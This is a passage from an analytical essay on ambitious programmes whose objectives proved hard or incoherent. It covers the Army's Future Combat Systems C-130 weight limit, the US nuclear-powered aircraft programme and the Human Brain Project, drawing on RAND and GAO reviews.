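Army combat vehicles have also historically gained about 25% in weight over their service lives as the Army added armour and equipment. To weigh 34,000 pounds after that much growth, a vehicle would have to start at 34,000 ÷ 1.25 = 27,200 pounds, or 13.6 tons. The contractors' lightest estimate was about 65% above this starting weight, even though it left out parts that the crew would need to refit after landing.

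Each of these figures is somewhat flexible. The 25% comes from past vehicles, and a strict programme might do better. The aircraft can carry more than 17 tons to a good runway at sea level. Boeing's team also expected new weight-saving technologies to more than offset future growth. But the Army had wanted the C-130 largely because it could use rough airstrips near the fighting, and it would lose that advantage if the aircraft could carry the vehicle only to good runways.

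Experts had warned the Army about the problem at least four times, and three of the warnings came from the Army's own transport engineers. *C-130 Transportability of Army Vehicles*, an earlier paper by those engineers, had described C-130 transport as "paramount" among the programme's requirements.

- **June 2002.** The transport engineers warned that a vehicle of 38,000 pounds or more would severely limit the aircraft in hot weather or at altitude. Taking off from Denver in otherwise ideal conditions, even an unarmoured C-130 with that load would have a round-trip range of only 275 miles.
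- **August 2002.** After studying the growth of five families of combat vehicles, they advised planning for a 25% increase. If a 38,000-pound vehicle gained just 12.5%, a C-130H could carry it 30 nautical miles in ideal conditions. If it gained 25%, the range would be zero.
- **September 2002.** Boeing's team recommended a limit of 13.7 or 15.2 tons, depending on how close the nearest extra fuel was. It assumed a flight of at least 1,000 nautical miles, much further than the Army eventually required, so this warning is less telling than the others.
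- **April 2003.** The transport engineers wrote that vehicles at the upper limit might not be transportable in hot or high places such as Afghanistan. At the contractors' estimated weights, they "will not be capable of C-130 internal air transport".

The Army settled on 19 tons only after the first three warnings. It seems to have reduced the required range instead. A draft of August 2002 required a loaded C-130 to fly at least 750 nautical miles. The minimum fell to 500 by January 2003 and to 250 in the version approved that April. RAND suggests that doubts about the C-130 may explain these changes. The shorter range made the requirement easier to meet on paper but did not make the vehicles lighter.

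Two other reviewers commented in 2005 that the key performance parameters, taken together, left designers "little or no trade space", so they had little room to give up some of one quality for more of another. The battle laboratory answered that the parameters were challenging and would evolve. RAND found that the laboratory answered many comments by restating the questioned passage. RAND can't say whether the reviews had little effect because they came too late, because the requirements were already too rigid or because the reviewers had too little power, but it suspects all three.

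### Why the limit was so hard to remove

In January 2000 the programme manager told companies interested in bidding that C-130 transport was the only "non-tradable requirement". DARPA's invitation for proposals added a second, that each vehicle weigh less than 20 tons when ready for combat. Designers could in principle trade off everything else. Fixing these two requirements settled, before anyone had done the analysis, that designers would sacrifice protection to meet the weight limit whenever the two conflicted.

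In wargames during the late 1990s, officers imagined a large aircraft that could take off vertically and carry armoured vehicles behind enemy lines. No such aircraft existed. The Marine Corps' V-22 takes off vertically but can lift only about 5 tons that way. The officers therefore used the C-130's capacity as a placeholder. In October 2002 the Army removed its heavy-lift aircraft project from its long-term spending plan, but engineers were still designing vehicles to fit the C-130's capacity.

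Some leaders regarded the limit as a "forcing function", a target so demanding that engineers would have to invent something to get near it. Even if the vehicles missed it, they would be lighter, burn less fuel and cross more bridges. Lieutenant General Joe Yakovac, who managed the programme from 2001 to 2003, said in 2009 that the vehicle "was never meant to fly inside of a C-130", at least in one piece. Army Secretary Francis Harvey called the limit a "design template" in 2005. But years into the programme, some officers representing the vehicles' future users insisted that they needed to fly the vehicles into battle in C-130s.

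These two groups could disagree about whether the same 24-ton design had failed. It was too heavy for an officer planning to load it onto a C-130, but someone who valued the limit as a way to discipline engineers might consider it a success, since the vehicle could have weighed 30 tons without the limit. A forcing function has no success criterion unless somebody specifies how close to the target is close enough, and nobody appears to have done so. It also works badly as a non-tradable requirement, because engineers who can't relax an unreachable limit have to cut weight elsewhere, even when what they cut matters more than meeting the limit.

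Meanwhile the Army built other plans on the assumption that the vehicles would fit. All four versions of the Operational and Organizational Plan listed C-130 transport among six key assumptions. The brigade was supposed to land at many small airstrips at once, deep in enemy territory, and attack from unexpected directions. Shinseki's 96-hour target also depended on the C-130. A 2001 RAND study had found that the larger C-17 and C-5 jets could not meet the target alone, because there were too few suitable runways and too little parking space. Without the C-130, the timetable would not have worked even in theory, so removing it would have meant rewriting the plans for how the brigade would reach a war and fight there.

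The timetable was doubtful in any case. Before May 2003, the Army compared ways of getting C-130-sized vehicles from Washington State to Afghanistan and found that sending them by sea was significantly faster than flying them, even though Afghanistan has no coast. In 2005 it dropped the 96-hour target but kept the C-130 requirement that the target had helped to justify.

Engineers who wanted a requirement relaxed had to submit a formal change proposal and typically waited 6 to 18 months for an answer. At one point the team for the manned vehicles had written 147 proposals, of which the Army had approved 17. Former staff recalled that officials from the command responsible for requirements usually told them to "work the problems harder". RAND cautions that nobody can now establish how often this happened or why, and some of the proposals may have deserved to fail. Officials had also described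 the new force to Congress and the press so ambitiously that it was difficult to ask for less.

### Keeping the number

At the May 2003 review, every vehicle was projected to weigh at least 19 tons, even when stripped down for flight. A June estimate put the lightest, a command vehicle, at 21.5 tons and the mobile howitzer at 25.3. Over the next three years, the Army relaxed nearly all the requirements connected to the weight limit.

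| | Early requirement | Later requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition on board | Full fighting load | Enough for "limited defensive operations" |
| Fuel on board | Three quarters of a tank | A quarter of a tank |
| People on board | Full crew and passengers | Operating crew only |
| Protection against 14.5 mm machine guns | Built into the vehicle | Add-on armour allowed, fitted after landing |
| Time from landing to full combat readiness | 30 minutes | 4 to 6 hours |

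The Army also let the weight of a fully equipped vehicle rise, to 24 tons in 2006, 27.4 tons in January 2008 and later 30 tons. Engineers spoke of a "death spiral", in which heavier armour required a bigger engine and stronger suspension, which added more weight. The official limit for a vehicle carried by air remained 19 tons, and the higher figures that engineers were using never appeared in the top-level requirements documents.

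The limit was originally a proxy for something the Army wanted, a force that could fly in and fight. A January 2000 draft said the vehicles must be able to fight "immediately upon arrival". Under the later rules, a vehicle could meet the limit and still need up to six hours of work, with lifting equipment, before it was ready to fight. An enemy less than six hours away could attack while the crews were bolting on armour, so the C-130s would have to land far from the fighting, and the Army would lose most of the advantage of flying the vehicles in. RAND observes that the plan for the brigade was supposed to shape the requirements, but the Army kept adjusting the plan to suit one requirement.

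Something similar happened to the programme as a whole in January 2007, when the Army cut the 18 systems to 14 to save money, though the cost estimate fell only from $120.2 billion to $113.2 billion. The Army removed two of the four classes of drone and two versions of an armed robot, one of them for reconnaissance, and postponed a system of networked munitions. To compensate in part, it bought more ground sensors and more of the largest drones. But some of the discarded systems were meant to supply the information that would replace armour, and RAND found little explanation of how 14 systems would deliver everything the Army had promised from 18.

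### Did anyone need the C-130?

Congress ordered an independent review of the programme from the Institute for Defense Analyses. According to Government Executive's *Review of Army combat program challenges need for lighter vehicles*, the institute reported in 2006 that it found no operational scenario that would require the Army to move the vehicles by C-130. The military already had or planned enough C-17s and C-5s for the vehicles that needed to fly, and most would travel by land and sea.

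By then the projected weights were between 24 and 28 tons. A congressional aide told Government Executive that a 20-ton vehicle built with available technology would sacrifice "too much lethality and survivability". Defenders of the limit replied that it forced the Army to build a vehicle that could get through narrow streets and over weak bridges. That is a good reason to build a light vehicle, but not to base the limit on the capacity of a particular aircraft. The Army could have set a limit for bridges directly. It left its plans for the vehicles' size unchanged.

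Even given the institute's finding, the Army may well have been right that it lacked a way to fly armoured vehicles around a theatre of war. In November 2009, after the cancellation, the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the Pentagon seemed to have closed its gap in long-distance airlift but might face one in moving medium-weight equipment within a war zone. The Army and the Air Force still disagreed about what a new aircraft for that job should do. Owen (2014) argued in *Joint Force Quarterly* that current and planned aircraft still fell seriously short of what Army planners wanted for moving land forces. But that was a problem with the available aircraft, and the programme tried to solve it by redesigning the vehicles.

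### The case that the programme was only badly run

RAND concludes overall that the Army's intent was "largely correct" but that the execution "faced far too many challenges". It does not conclude that the goal was incoherent. Much of the evidence supports RAND's judgement.

The schedule is the most obvious example. The Army moved full development from 2006 to 2003, which halved the time for working out what it wanted. The battle laboratory started drafting requirements in March 2002 and had more than 550 by mid-July, the largest set the Army had ever written. Hardly anyone had time to check whether they were feasible or compatible. In slides prepared for its Vice Chief of Staff in 2009, the Army said the programme had "rushed to failure".

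Many of the requirements also had little to do with the central idea. Each branch of the Army could add its own, and few were removed. The gun vehicle had to run silently on batteries for eight hours, survive the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, protect its crew from chemical weapons for six hours without masks, and produce 4.1 gallons of water per soldier per day. RAND calls fitting all this into a vehicle that a C-130 could carry "an impossible task". A firmer manager could have cut half the requirements without changing Shinseki's vision.

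Designing a brigade as a whole, so that its vehicles, drones and radios worked together from the start, was a sensible idea that many of RAND's interviewees wanted to keep. By 2009 most of the critical technologies had matured enough for engineers to demonstrate prototypes in realistic conditions.

RAND's study may be generous about the Army's intentions, since the Army paid for it and many of the interviewees had worked on the programme, but its detailed findings are critical. It found that the plan's two most important capabilities, C-130 transport and real-time tactical intelligence, also had the weakest technical basis, and that the concept "collapsed" when the Army could not achieve them. Better management would have exposed this earlier and at lower cost, but would not have increased what a C-130 can carry.

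RAND's verdict makes most sense if "intent" means a force that is easier to move, better informed and designed as a unit. That objective was hard but coherent, whereas the Army's written requirements were incoherent given the aircraft, armour and sensors it could expect by 2010. No law of physics ruled them out, and the wargames behind them were set around 2025. The Army brought the date forward but kept the weight limit, so requirements that might have been compatible with later technology conflicted with each other.

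### Which requirement had to go?

The Army could have met the weight limit for Future Combat Systems by giving up on matching a tank's protection, but it already had a vehicle like that, the Stryker, and would have had little reason to develop another. The Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured carrier bought as a stopgap, was based on an existing Canadian design and reached Iraq in late 2003, about three years after the Army signed the contract. It weighed 38,000 pounds, exactly the Future Combat Systems limit. Even so, Government Executive reported that it could fly on a C-130 only in ideal conditions, with Air Force waivers and without the add-on armour that crews used in Iraq.

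Giving up readiness on arrival, as the Army did, preserved the limit at the expense of its purpose.

The weight limit is the best candidate for relaxation. RAND describes the design at 30 tons as "realistic but still challenging", which is close to a definition of a hard objective. Raising the limit would have meant giving up the Army's plan to land armoured brigades on small airstrips behind enemy lines, but its designs could not support that plan anyway, and the Institute for Defense Analyses had found no scenario that required it. C-17s could still have carried the 30-ton vehicles, two of which weigh about as much as one tank.

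Dropping the limit would not have allowed the Army to keep every promise. A 30-ton vehicle weighs less than half as much as an Abrams, so it would still have depended on the network to survive as well as one. Relying on the network against tank formations in open country was a gamble on technology that might have succeeded. But the sensors of the time could not have given the warning the plan required against a bomb buried in a road or a gunman in a crowd. The Army would also have had to specify the kinds of war in which the vehicle needed to match a tank. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that the vehicles would be cancelled, partly because trading armour for information did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan.

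The Army nearly changed the limit. In November 2007 the command responsible for requirements recommended replacing the C-130 requirement with one that three vehicles fit on a C-17, and raising the weight to 27.4 tons. It wrote both changes into a new requirements document, but the Army and Pentagon boards that had to approve it never did. When the programme ended in 2009, the official requirement was still a 19-ton vehicle that could fly on a C-130.

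## The American nuclear-powered aircraft programme

From 1946 to 1961 the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, tried to develop an aircraft powered by a nuclear reactor. Unlike the Army, which kept one non-tradable requirement throughout Future Combat Systems, the programme's sponsors kept changing its objective. The GAO, which reviewed the programme in 1963, put its cost at $1,040 million. When President John F. Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961, no aircraft had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype.

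The attraction of nuclear power was range. *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft* (Ellis, 1950), a report from the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated that a reactor holding about 200 pounds of uranium-235 could keep an aircraft flying at the speed of sound for at least 100 hours. Such a bomber could reach any target in the world from the United States and return without refuelling.

In September 1948 the Lexington Project, a study group the AEC had engaged at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that some version of nuclear flight was probably achievable, though success was not guaranteed. The chronology in *Giving Wings To The Atom* gives the group's forecast as 15 to 20 years and $2 billion.

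### Reactor, shield and aircraft

An ordinary jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and lets it expand through a turbine and out of a nozzle. In a nuclear jet engine, a reactor supplies the heat. General Electric worked on the "direct cycle", in which the air flows through the reactor. Pratt & Whitney worked on the "indirect cycle", in which liquid metal carries the heat from the reactor to radiators in the engine.

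Either way, the crew needs a shield that combines heavy materials such as lead to stop gamma rays with light ones such as hydrogen or boron to stop neutrons. The difficulty comes from how the shield affects the rest of the aircraft.

1. A heavier aircraft needs more thrust. In level flight, thrust equals weight divided by the ratio of lift to drag. Ellis guessed that an aircraft flying at the speed of sound would weigh 350,000 to 450,000 pounds, given a ratio of about 9. At 400,000 pounds it would need about 44,000 pounds of thrust, and every extra 9,000 pounds of shield would add another 1,000.
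2. More thrust takes more heat. Engineers can either enlarge the reactor's core, which contains the fuel, or get more heat from each cubic inch of it.
3. A larger core needs a larger shield. Suppose the shield is a shell one metre thick around a spherical core. Doubling the core's diameter from one metre to two gives eight times the volume in which to produce heat, but the shell then contains more than twice as much material.
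4. A smaller core has to run hotter to deliver the same heat, and its fuel elements must survive in fast-moving hot air or corrosive liquid metal.

Ellis called the balance between reactor temperature and aircraft weight the most important compromise in the design. Air carries heat poorly, so the direct cycle needed a large core and a heavy shield. The indirect cycle used liquid metal, which allowed a smaller core. But in November 1959 the AEC noted that nobody had used the chosen coolant in a reactor, that the structural alloy was still under development, and that Pratt & Whitney had never built or operated a reactor after eight years on the programme.

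Designers could save weight by dividing the shield, with part around the reactor and part around the crew. This left the rest of the aircraft exposed to radiation, so the programme also had to find out what radiation did to tyres, oils, insulation and electronics.

### What the tests achieved

Several parts of the task proved difficult but achievable. In November 1954 Oak Ridge ran a small reactor with circulating liquid fuel, which produced up to 2.5 megawatts at the temperatures a jet engine needs. On 31 January 1956 General Electric ran a modified jet engine on the ground using only heat from a reactor, the first time anyone had done so. *Comprehensive Technical Report, General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (Thornton and Rothstein, 1962) records that a second test reactor operated for 1,500 hours. By January 1961 a third test reactor, laid out horizontally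 as it would be in an aircraft, had started two jet engines without any chemical fuel.

Meanwhile, the aircraft manufacturer Convair flew a converted B-36 bomber, the NB-36H, with a working reactor on board. Conventional engines drove the aircraft, and the crew sat in a compartment lined with lead and rubber that weighed about 11 tons. Its 47 flights between September 1955 and March 1957 let engineers measure radiation and test shielding, but the reactor produced only about one megawatt. Oak Ridge had planned a 60-megawatt reactor just to investigate the engineering problems of the more powerful reactors a supersonic bomber would need. The AEC cancelled the 60-megawatt reactor in 1957, before it ran.

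Fuel elements remained the main obstacle. General Electric planned two versions of its flight engine. The first would use nichrome fuel elements, heat the air to about 1,500°F at the turbine and produce about 26,000 pounds of thrust at sea level. The second would reach 1,700°F and produce 42,000 pounds, but it depended on better fuel elements still in development. In 1959 the AEC's scientific advisers judged that the first version could fly an experimental aircraft, but they were counting on the better fuel for a useful military one.

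### Eight objectives in nine years

The GAO lists eight successive objectives between April 1952 and March 1961, so the average one lasted about 13 months.

| Period | Objective | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 – May 1953 | Fly a test aircraft, the X-6, in 1956–57 | The National Security Council judged the programme unnecessary for national security |
| May 1953 – November 1954 | Research on reactors and components | The Air Force and AEC declared an urgent need for the aircraft |
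| November 1954 – December 1956 | A bomber, WS-125A, capable of a supersonic dash | The administration cancelled it after a meeting with President Eisenhower |
| January – March 1957 | Experimental development, with no flight planned | The Air Force set flight dates after a congressional subcommittee asked for a definite aim |
| April 1957 – February 1958 | Experimental development leading to flight | Eisenhower rejected an early flight and asked for a militarily useful aircraft |
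| March – October 1958 | A subsonic military aircraft flying at low level | The Air Force adopted a more specific mission |
| October 1958 – July 1959 | CAMAL, an aircraft that would stay airborne with missiles and could also attack at low level | The Pentagon's research director, Herbert York, deferred plans for flight |
| July 1959 – March 1961 | High-performance reactors, with one engine to fly in the mid-1960s | Kennedy cancelled the programme |

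The National Security Council's decision in 1953 could have ended the programme, but General Electric continued on a smaller budget, partly with money left over from earlier years. The chairman of the committee linking the Pentagon to the AEC told Congress that the military requirement of 1951 was still valid. By December the Air Force was telling the AEC that a nuclear bomber might be ready by 1960.

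WS-125A was the most ambitious version. In March 1955 the Air Force asked for a bomber that could take off from deep inside the United States, reach any target by a roundabout route and return. It was to cruise at about nine tenths of the speed of sound, dash at supersonic speed near the target with help from chemical fuel, and enter service in 1963. As engineers designed the reactors in detail, the limits of available materials forced them to predict a shorter dash and a heavier aircraft. In February 1957 the Air Force told General Electric that the company's engine was not expected to perform well enough for this mission, and that it was not prepared to sponsor a weapon with lower performance.

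Later that year, two Air Force panels concluded that nobody could meet the requirement with existing technology, and a Pentagon panel agreed in February 1958. The Air Force left the requirement formally in force until November 1960.

Changing the mission helped the programme survive because each change replaced the standard it was failing to meet, though nobody seems to have planned this. Sceptics in Washington pushed the aim back towards research in 1953, 1956 and 1959, and the Air Force raised it again in between. Returning to research was an easier decision than cancellation, and it kept the staff and contractors who could then propose the next aircraft. The expected first flight was four or five years away in 1952 and still about five years away in 1960.

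### Two sponsors waiting for each other

The AEC paid for the reactor and its shielding, and the Air Force paid for the engine machinery and the airframe. Each spent a little over $500 million. The Navy, which wanted a seaplane, contributed $14 million.

The AEC's contract with General Electric called for a reactor that would fulfil "the Air Force's requirements". In December 1957, however, the Secretary of the Air Force wrote that the service had not decided whether its bomber would fly high and supersonic, fly low and subsonic, or launch missiles. The Secretary thought it unwise to decide until the performance, shielding and weight of the nuclear engine were clearer. In July 1959 the AEC's chairman asked the Pentagon for specific requirements so that the AEC could set its "nuclear criteria". Each sponsor needed the other's answer before it could settle its own. A good engineering team can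 handle this loop by guessing, calculating and revising, but it needs authority over both the aircraft and the reactor.

On paper, one person had some of that authority. From 1952 the same Air Force officer headed both agencies' aircraft reactor offices, which merged in 1957. Poor communication between the agencies therefore does not fully explain the trouble. The officer could coordinate the contractors, but more senior people set the military requirement and the budgets separately.

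One cost was a hangar in Idaho, which the AEC built for about $8 million to test the engine both on the ground and in an aircraft. In December 1958, with construction under way, the AEC's commissioners decided that no AEC site could be used as a base for test flights. Builders essentially finished the hangar in July 1959, the month York deferred flight. The AEC did not tell York's office about the December decision until September. Three years later, the building had been used only for storage.

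Outside reviewers didn't resolve the conflict either. The GAO counted at least 14 reviews between April 1955 and July 1960, most of them by temporary groups that relied on briefings and short visits to the contractors. It could check the membership of five groups, and only one of their 28 members had served on more than one group.

Aviation Week (1963) summarized the GAO's findings as saying that continual reviews and reorientations had doomed the programme. The GAO itself was more cautious. It said that a project of this size needs some stability in its objectives, but it didn't judge whether the individual changes were justified, and it thought nobody could measure their effect precisely. An Air Force official replied that the goal had shifted because managers kept comparing what was achievable with what the service needed. That is a fair defence of any one change, but it also suggests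 that what was achievable and what the service needed never matched for long.

### Missiles and better bombers

The Air Force began work on ballistic missiles and the nuclear aircraft at about the same time, in 1946. By 1961 the missiles could do much of what the Air Force had wanted the aircraft to do. In *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy (1961) asked for more Polaris missiles, which submarines could launch from hiding, and more production capacity for Minuteman missiles in hardened sites. He also cut the B-70, a conventionally fuelled bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound, to a few prototypes because missiles would be in place before it was.

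In his message cancelling the nuclear aircraft, Kennedy said that a militarily useful version was still "very remote" and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. He did not give missiles as the reason, but he also requested money to be able to keep one eighth of the heavy bombers in the air at any time, and to develop a 1,000-mile missile for the existing B-52. Together these would do most of CAMAL's job without a reactor.

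Conventional aircraft had improved too. In 1959 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, citing a Pentagon study, told Congress that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over chemically fuelled ones. The requirement that a nuclear aircraft be militarily useful became harder to meet each year, even if nobody rewrote it, because usefulness depends on the alternatives.

### Was it only hard?

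L.A. Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011) quotes a newspaper report from 1 April 1961 in which General Electric disputed both Kennedy's pessimism and the $1 billion estimate. The company had a great deal of business to lose, but a Pentagon advisory group had also reported in early 1960 that neither engine cycle faced a fundamental limitation and that flight in the mid-1960s was possible. The Lexington Project's forecast of $2 billion also looks fairly accurate, since the programme had spent about half of that after 15 years and Kennedy expected it to need at least as much again.

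Supporters of an early flight added that first prototypes always perform poorly and that aviation had advanced by flying them anyway. York answered in July 1959 that the programme had spent most of its money looking for short cuts to flight and very little on a high-performance reactor. It was still at least four years from an aircraft that "can just barely fly", and York saw little room to improve the engine afterwards.

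Both sides could be right, because they had different aircraft in mind. The X-6 was a hard objective. The military requirement behind it was only for a nuclear power plant suitable for aircraft, and the later ground tests suggest that engineers could eventually have flown one. The WS-125A bomber was incoherent given the materials of the 1950s and a service date of 1963. It also had a basing problem that no fuel element could solve. The Air Force wanted to base it deep inland, but in December 1957 a Pentagon committee on hazards advised keeping test flights over the ocean if a crash could release significant radioactive material. Wartime rules might have been looser, but crews would have had to train in peacetime.

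CAMAL is the version that could most plausibly have met all its requirements. It gave up the supersonic dash, and studies by Convair and Lockheed indicated that General Electric's hotter engine might power it. But that engine did not yet exist, and by June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not state a military requirement for any nuclear aircraft, though they still saw "considerable military potential" in one. The programme never had both an engine design that existing materials could support and an agreed military need for the aircraft.

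York's memorandum explained why it had become so hard to settle whether the aircraft was needed. No dependable nuclear aircraft could enter service before about 1970, and nobody knew what the military would need then. So nobody could say what the aircraft would be for or prove that it would be useless. York and the Joint Chiefs concluded that the work should continue. In November 1960 the Air Force replaced its requirements with a new objective, a test aircraft for investigating what nuclear aircraft might be good for.

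## The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was a European research programme that ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and set out to simulate the human brain on a computer. It cost €607 million and produced detailed brain maps and a set of shared computing tools, but not a simulated brain. Unlike the nuclear aircraft programme, it began without a settled definition of success, which is partly why neuroscientists still disagree about whether it succeeded.

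### A brain within ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, founded the Blue Brain Project there in 2005 to simulate a small piece of rat cortex, the brain's outer layer. In his 2009 talk *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, Markram told the audience that it was possible to build a human brain "within 10 years" and that, if the work succeeded, a hologram would come to talk to them. While competing for European money, Markram (2012) published a timetable in Scientific American, with a complete rodent brain scheduled for 2014 and a complete human brain for 2023.

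In its 2010 proposal, the Human Brain Project described its main goal more cautiously as paving the way to a simulation of the complete brain. But it also undertook to "completely solve" the technological challenges of simulating the brain down to the molecular level. Its "litmus test for success" was to compare experimental data with the models' emergent properties, meaning behaviour that nobody programs in directly, such as a rhythm that spreads through a circuit. Researchers would then connect the models to robots and compare their memory and intelligence with those of animals and people. The proposal did not specify which measurements a model had to match, or how closely.

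Markram's 2012 article contained a sharper test. Very young babies have some grasp of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 but not of higher ones, so a model of a newborn's brain should have the same ability and the same limit. That is a real success criterion, but researchers could not use it to judge a model of only part of the brain.

The European Commission was looking for "flagship" projects that would help European industry catch up in new technologies. A jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, chose the Human Brain Project and a graphene project from six finalists. The Commission announced the winners in January 2013 and promised each about €1 billion over ten years. Stefan Theil writes in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Scientific American, 2015) that officials seem to have looked less closely at feasibility than at the economic and political payoff. Christoph Ebell,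 who later became the project's executive director, told Theil that applicants came under pressure to make their plans sound more exciting, and then began repeating the bigger promises themselves.

The grant itself was mostly about computing. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists six platforms the project would build in its first phase, for brain data, simulation, supercomputing, medical records, brain-like chips and robots. The project would help scientists understand the brain and "ultimately" emulate its computational capabilities. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *HBP FPA*, a summary of the project's framework agreement, the platforms would also provide "high-fidelity reconstructions" of mouse and human brains.

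These are separate goals. A computing service can be useful to neuroscientists without containing a simulated brain, and a machine can match some of the brain's abilities without copying its cells. Because the project had all of these goals, its managers could later point to whichever one was going well.

### How much detail is enough?

A brain model can represent molecules, cells or circuits. A molecular model includes the chemistry inside each neuron. A cellular model gives each neuron its own branching shape and electrical behaviour. The coarsest kind, a population model, treats a large group of neurons as one unit with an average level of activity.

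Markram estimated that a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second could simulate a rat's 200 million neurons at the cellular level. Simulating a human brain, with 89 billion neurons, would require a machine about 1,000 times faster, and even that would be too slow for a molecular simulation. Yet the same article describes the eventual model as accurate "down to the level of molecules".

The right level of detail depends on what the model is for. A surgeon who wants to know where a patient's seizures begin may need only a model of neuron populations, whereas a chemist testing a drug needs a model that includes the receptors the drug acts on. "Simulate the human brain" doesn't specify a purpose, so it leaves the level of detail open. The objective would have been hard but coherent if it had included a purpose and a test.

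Getting enough data was another problem. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and Markram agreed with critics that nobody could measure them all. He planned to discover the rules by which neurons connect and use a computer to generate the wiring from them. The plan had some merit because no two brains are wired identically, so a model that followed the right rules could be realistic without copying anyone's brain.

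### A piece of rat cortex

The best example of the method is the reconstruction that Markram and the Blue Brain team published in 2015. It represents a column of cortex from a two-week-old rat, less than half a millimetre across and about two millimetres deep. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations*, a later study that used the model, reports that it has 31,346 neurons, about 8 million connections and about 37 million synapses. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

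The team started from three-dimensional tracings of real neurons and used an algorithm to place the cells in the column. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* describes how the algorithm wired them. The algorithm found the places where one neuron's outgoing fibre passed close to another's receiving branches, then narrowed these down using biological constraints, such as the typical number of synapses in a connection. So the 37 million synapses were predicted from sparse data rather than observed in a rat.

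Shortly before the reconstruction appeared, critics told Theil that Blue Brain's simulation did little to explain how a brain works. They argued that copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would reveal little about its software. (Researchers who want to explain artificial neural networks completely face a similar problem, even though they can read every connection.) The 2015 model did not answer this objection. A column of cortex cut off from the rest of the brain and body has no task to perform, so nobody could judge the simulated column by how well it performed one.

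Researchers could check the simulation's electrical activity. When Markram's team stimulated an earlier version in 2008, signals spread between the layers and oscillated as they do in slices of living brain, though nobody had programmed this behaviour. That is encouraging, but different models can produce the same activity. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate depends on the number of its synapses multiplied by their average strength. A model with 1,000 synapses of strength 1 and a model with 500 synapses of strength 2 then give the same rate, so researchers can't tell from a recording of the rate which is right. But if a disease destroys 200 synapses, the first model loses 20% of its input and the second loses 40%. The two models therefore give different predictions about the effects of the disease, which Markram wanted simulations to help answer questions about.

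A model also matches recordings more easily after it has been tuned to produce them. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* describes experiments on a later version with 211,712 neurons. These neurons still lacked most of their synapses, because in a real brain those come from regions outside the model. To compensate, the researchers fed random input into every cell, at levels an algorithm chose to make the network fire at low, irregular rates, as in a living animal. Lifelike firing rates therefore show that the tuning worked. A match with measurements not used in the tuning would be better evidence that the wiring is right.

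Markram's 2012 article describes the project's method as a loop. If a simulation's output matches the experimental data, the team adds detail and models a larger part of the brain. If it doesn't match, the team rechecks the data and refines the rules. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it never leads the team to conclude that the model is finished or that the approach is wrong. The work on rat cortex long outlasted the original timetable. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues published the physiology of the enlarged model in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (2026), more than two years after the Human Brain Project ended.

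In Technology Networks' *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, Markram said that his public claims were "vision statements" and that the grants set out scientific milestones and explained how the team would test its reconstructions. Milestones do let others check whether a team is doing the planned work. But the 2012 article gave dates for whole-brain simulations, and readers could hardly have known that these were less serious than the milestones in the grants.

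### The open letter

The first open revolt was over a narrower matter, the project's cuts to cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces perception, memory and thought. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), Miryam Naddaf reports that Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of this research in 2014. A network of 18 laboratories left the project.

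In July 2014 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter that criticized the project's science and management and threatened a boycott. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) mentions complaints from more than 150 leading neuroscientists, and Theil puts the total above 800 signatures. According to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), the signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize later that year. The 2010 proposal had listed Edvard Moser among the scientists interested in taking part.

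Many signatories had a stake in the dispute, because they were eligible for the project's money and reversing the cuts would help some of their fields. But a mediation committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project examined the dispute, and all but two agreed with the critics almost point by point. In their March 2015 report, they called the project "overly ambitious" about both simulating the whole brain and improving health. They also found that Markram belonged to every advisory board and also reported to them, and that several members of the board of directors had benefited from their own funding decisions.

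Seventeen months into the project, the mediators' first scientific recommendation was to define concrete long-term objectives that it could achieve in the time available. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that they also asked the directors to divide the simulation into smaller parts. The mediators fully supported the work on tools for organizing and sharing brain data.

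On 26 February 2015, shortly before the report came out, the board of directors voted to disband the executive committee. A 22-member board replaced it, according to Science|Business's *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*. Zachary Mainen, who had helped organize the letter, said it was unclear what practical difference this would make. The project did restore cognitive neuroscience, open more of its budget to competition and focus more on infrastructure.

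Future Combat Systems also had well-informed critics, but they sent their objections to the office that had written the requirements, which could respond by restating those requirements. The neuroscientists objected in public and could withhold their participation, which the project needed. The Commission had also expected national governments to pay much of the cost, and few had committed to doing so by late 2015. Theil doubts that the organizational changes would have happened without the revolt, since the Commission mentioned the management problems only after the letter.

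### What €607 million bought

The project's final funding was €607 million, well below the promised €1 billion. Naddaf reports that €406 million of it came from the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole amount as EU funding, but the project's closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, says it includes partners' contributions.

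Pipa and colleagues, an expert panel that evaluated the project for the Commission, credit it with more than 3,000 publications, 12 start-up companies and three main kinds of result.

- **A brain atlas.** Researchers photographed stained slices of donated brains, each 20 thousandths of a millimetre thick, and assembled them into more than 200 three-dimensional maps. The maps draw on several brains, so they show how the position of a region varies between people. Naddaf reports that scientists used the atlas to identify six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex.
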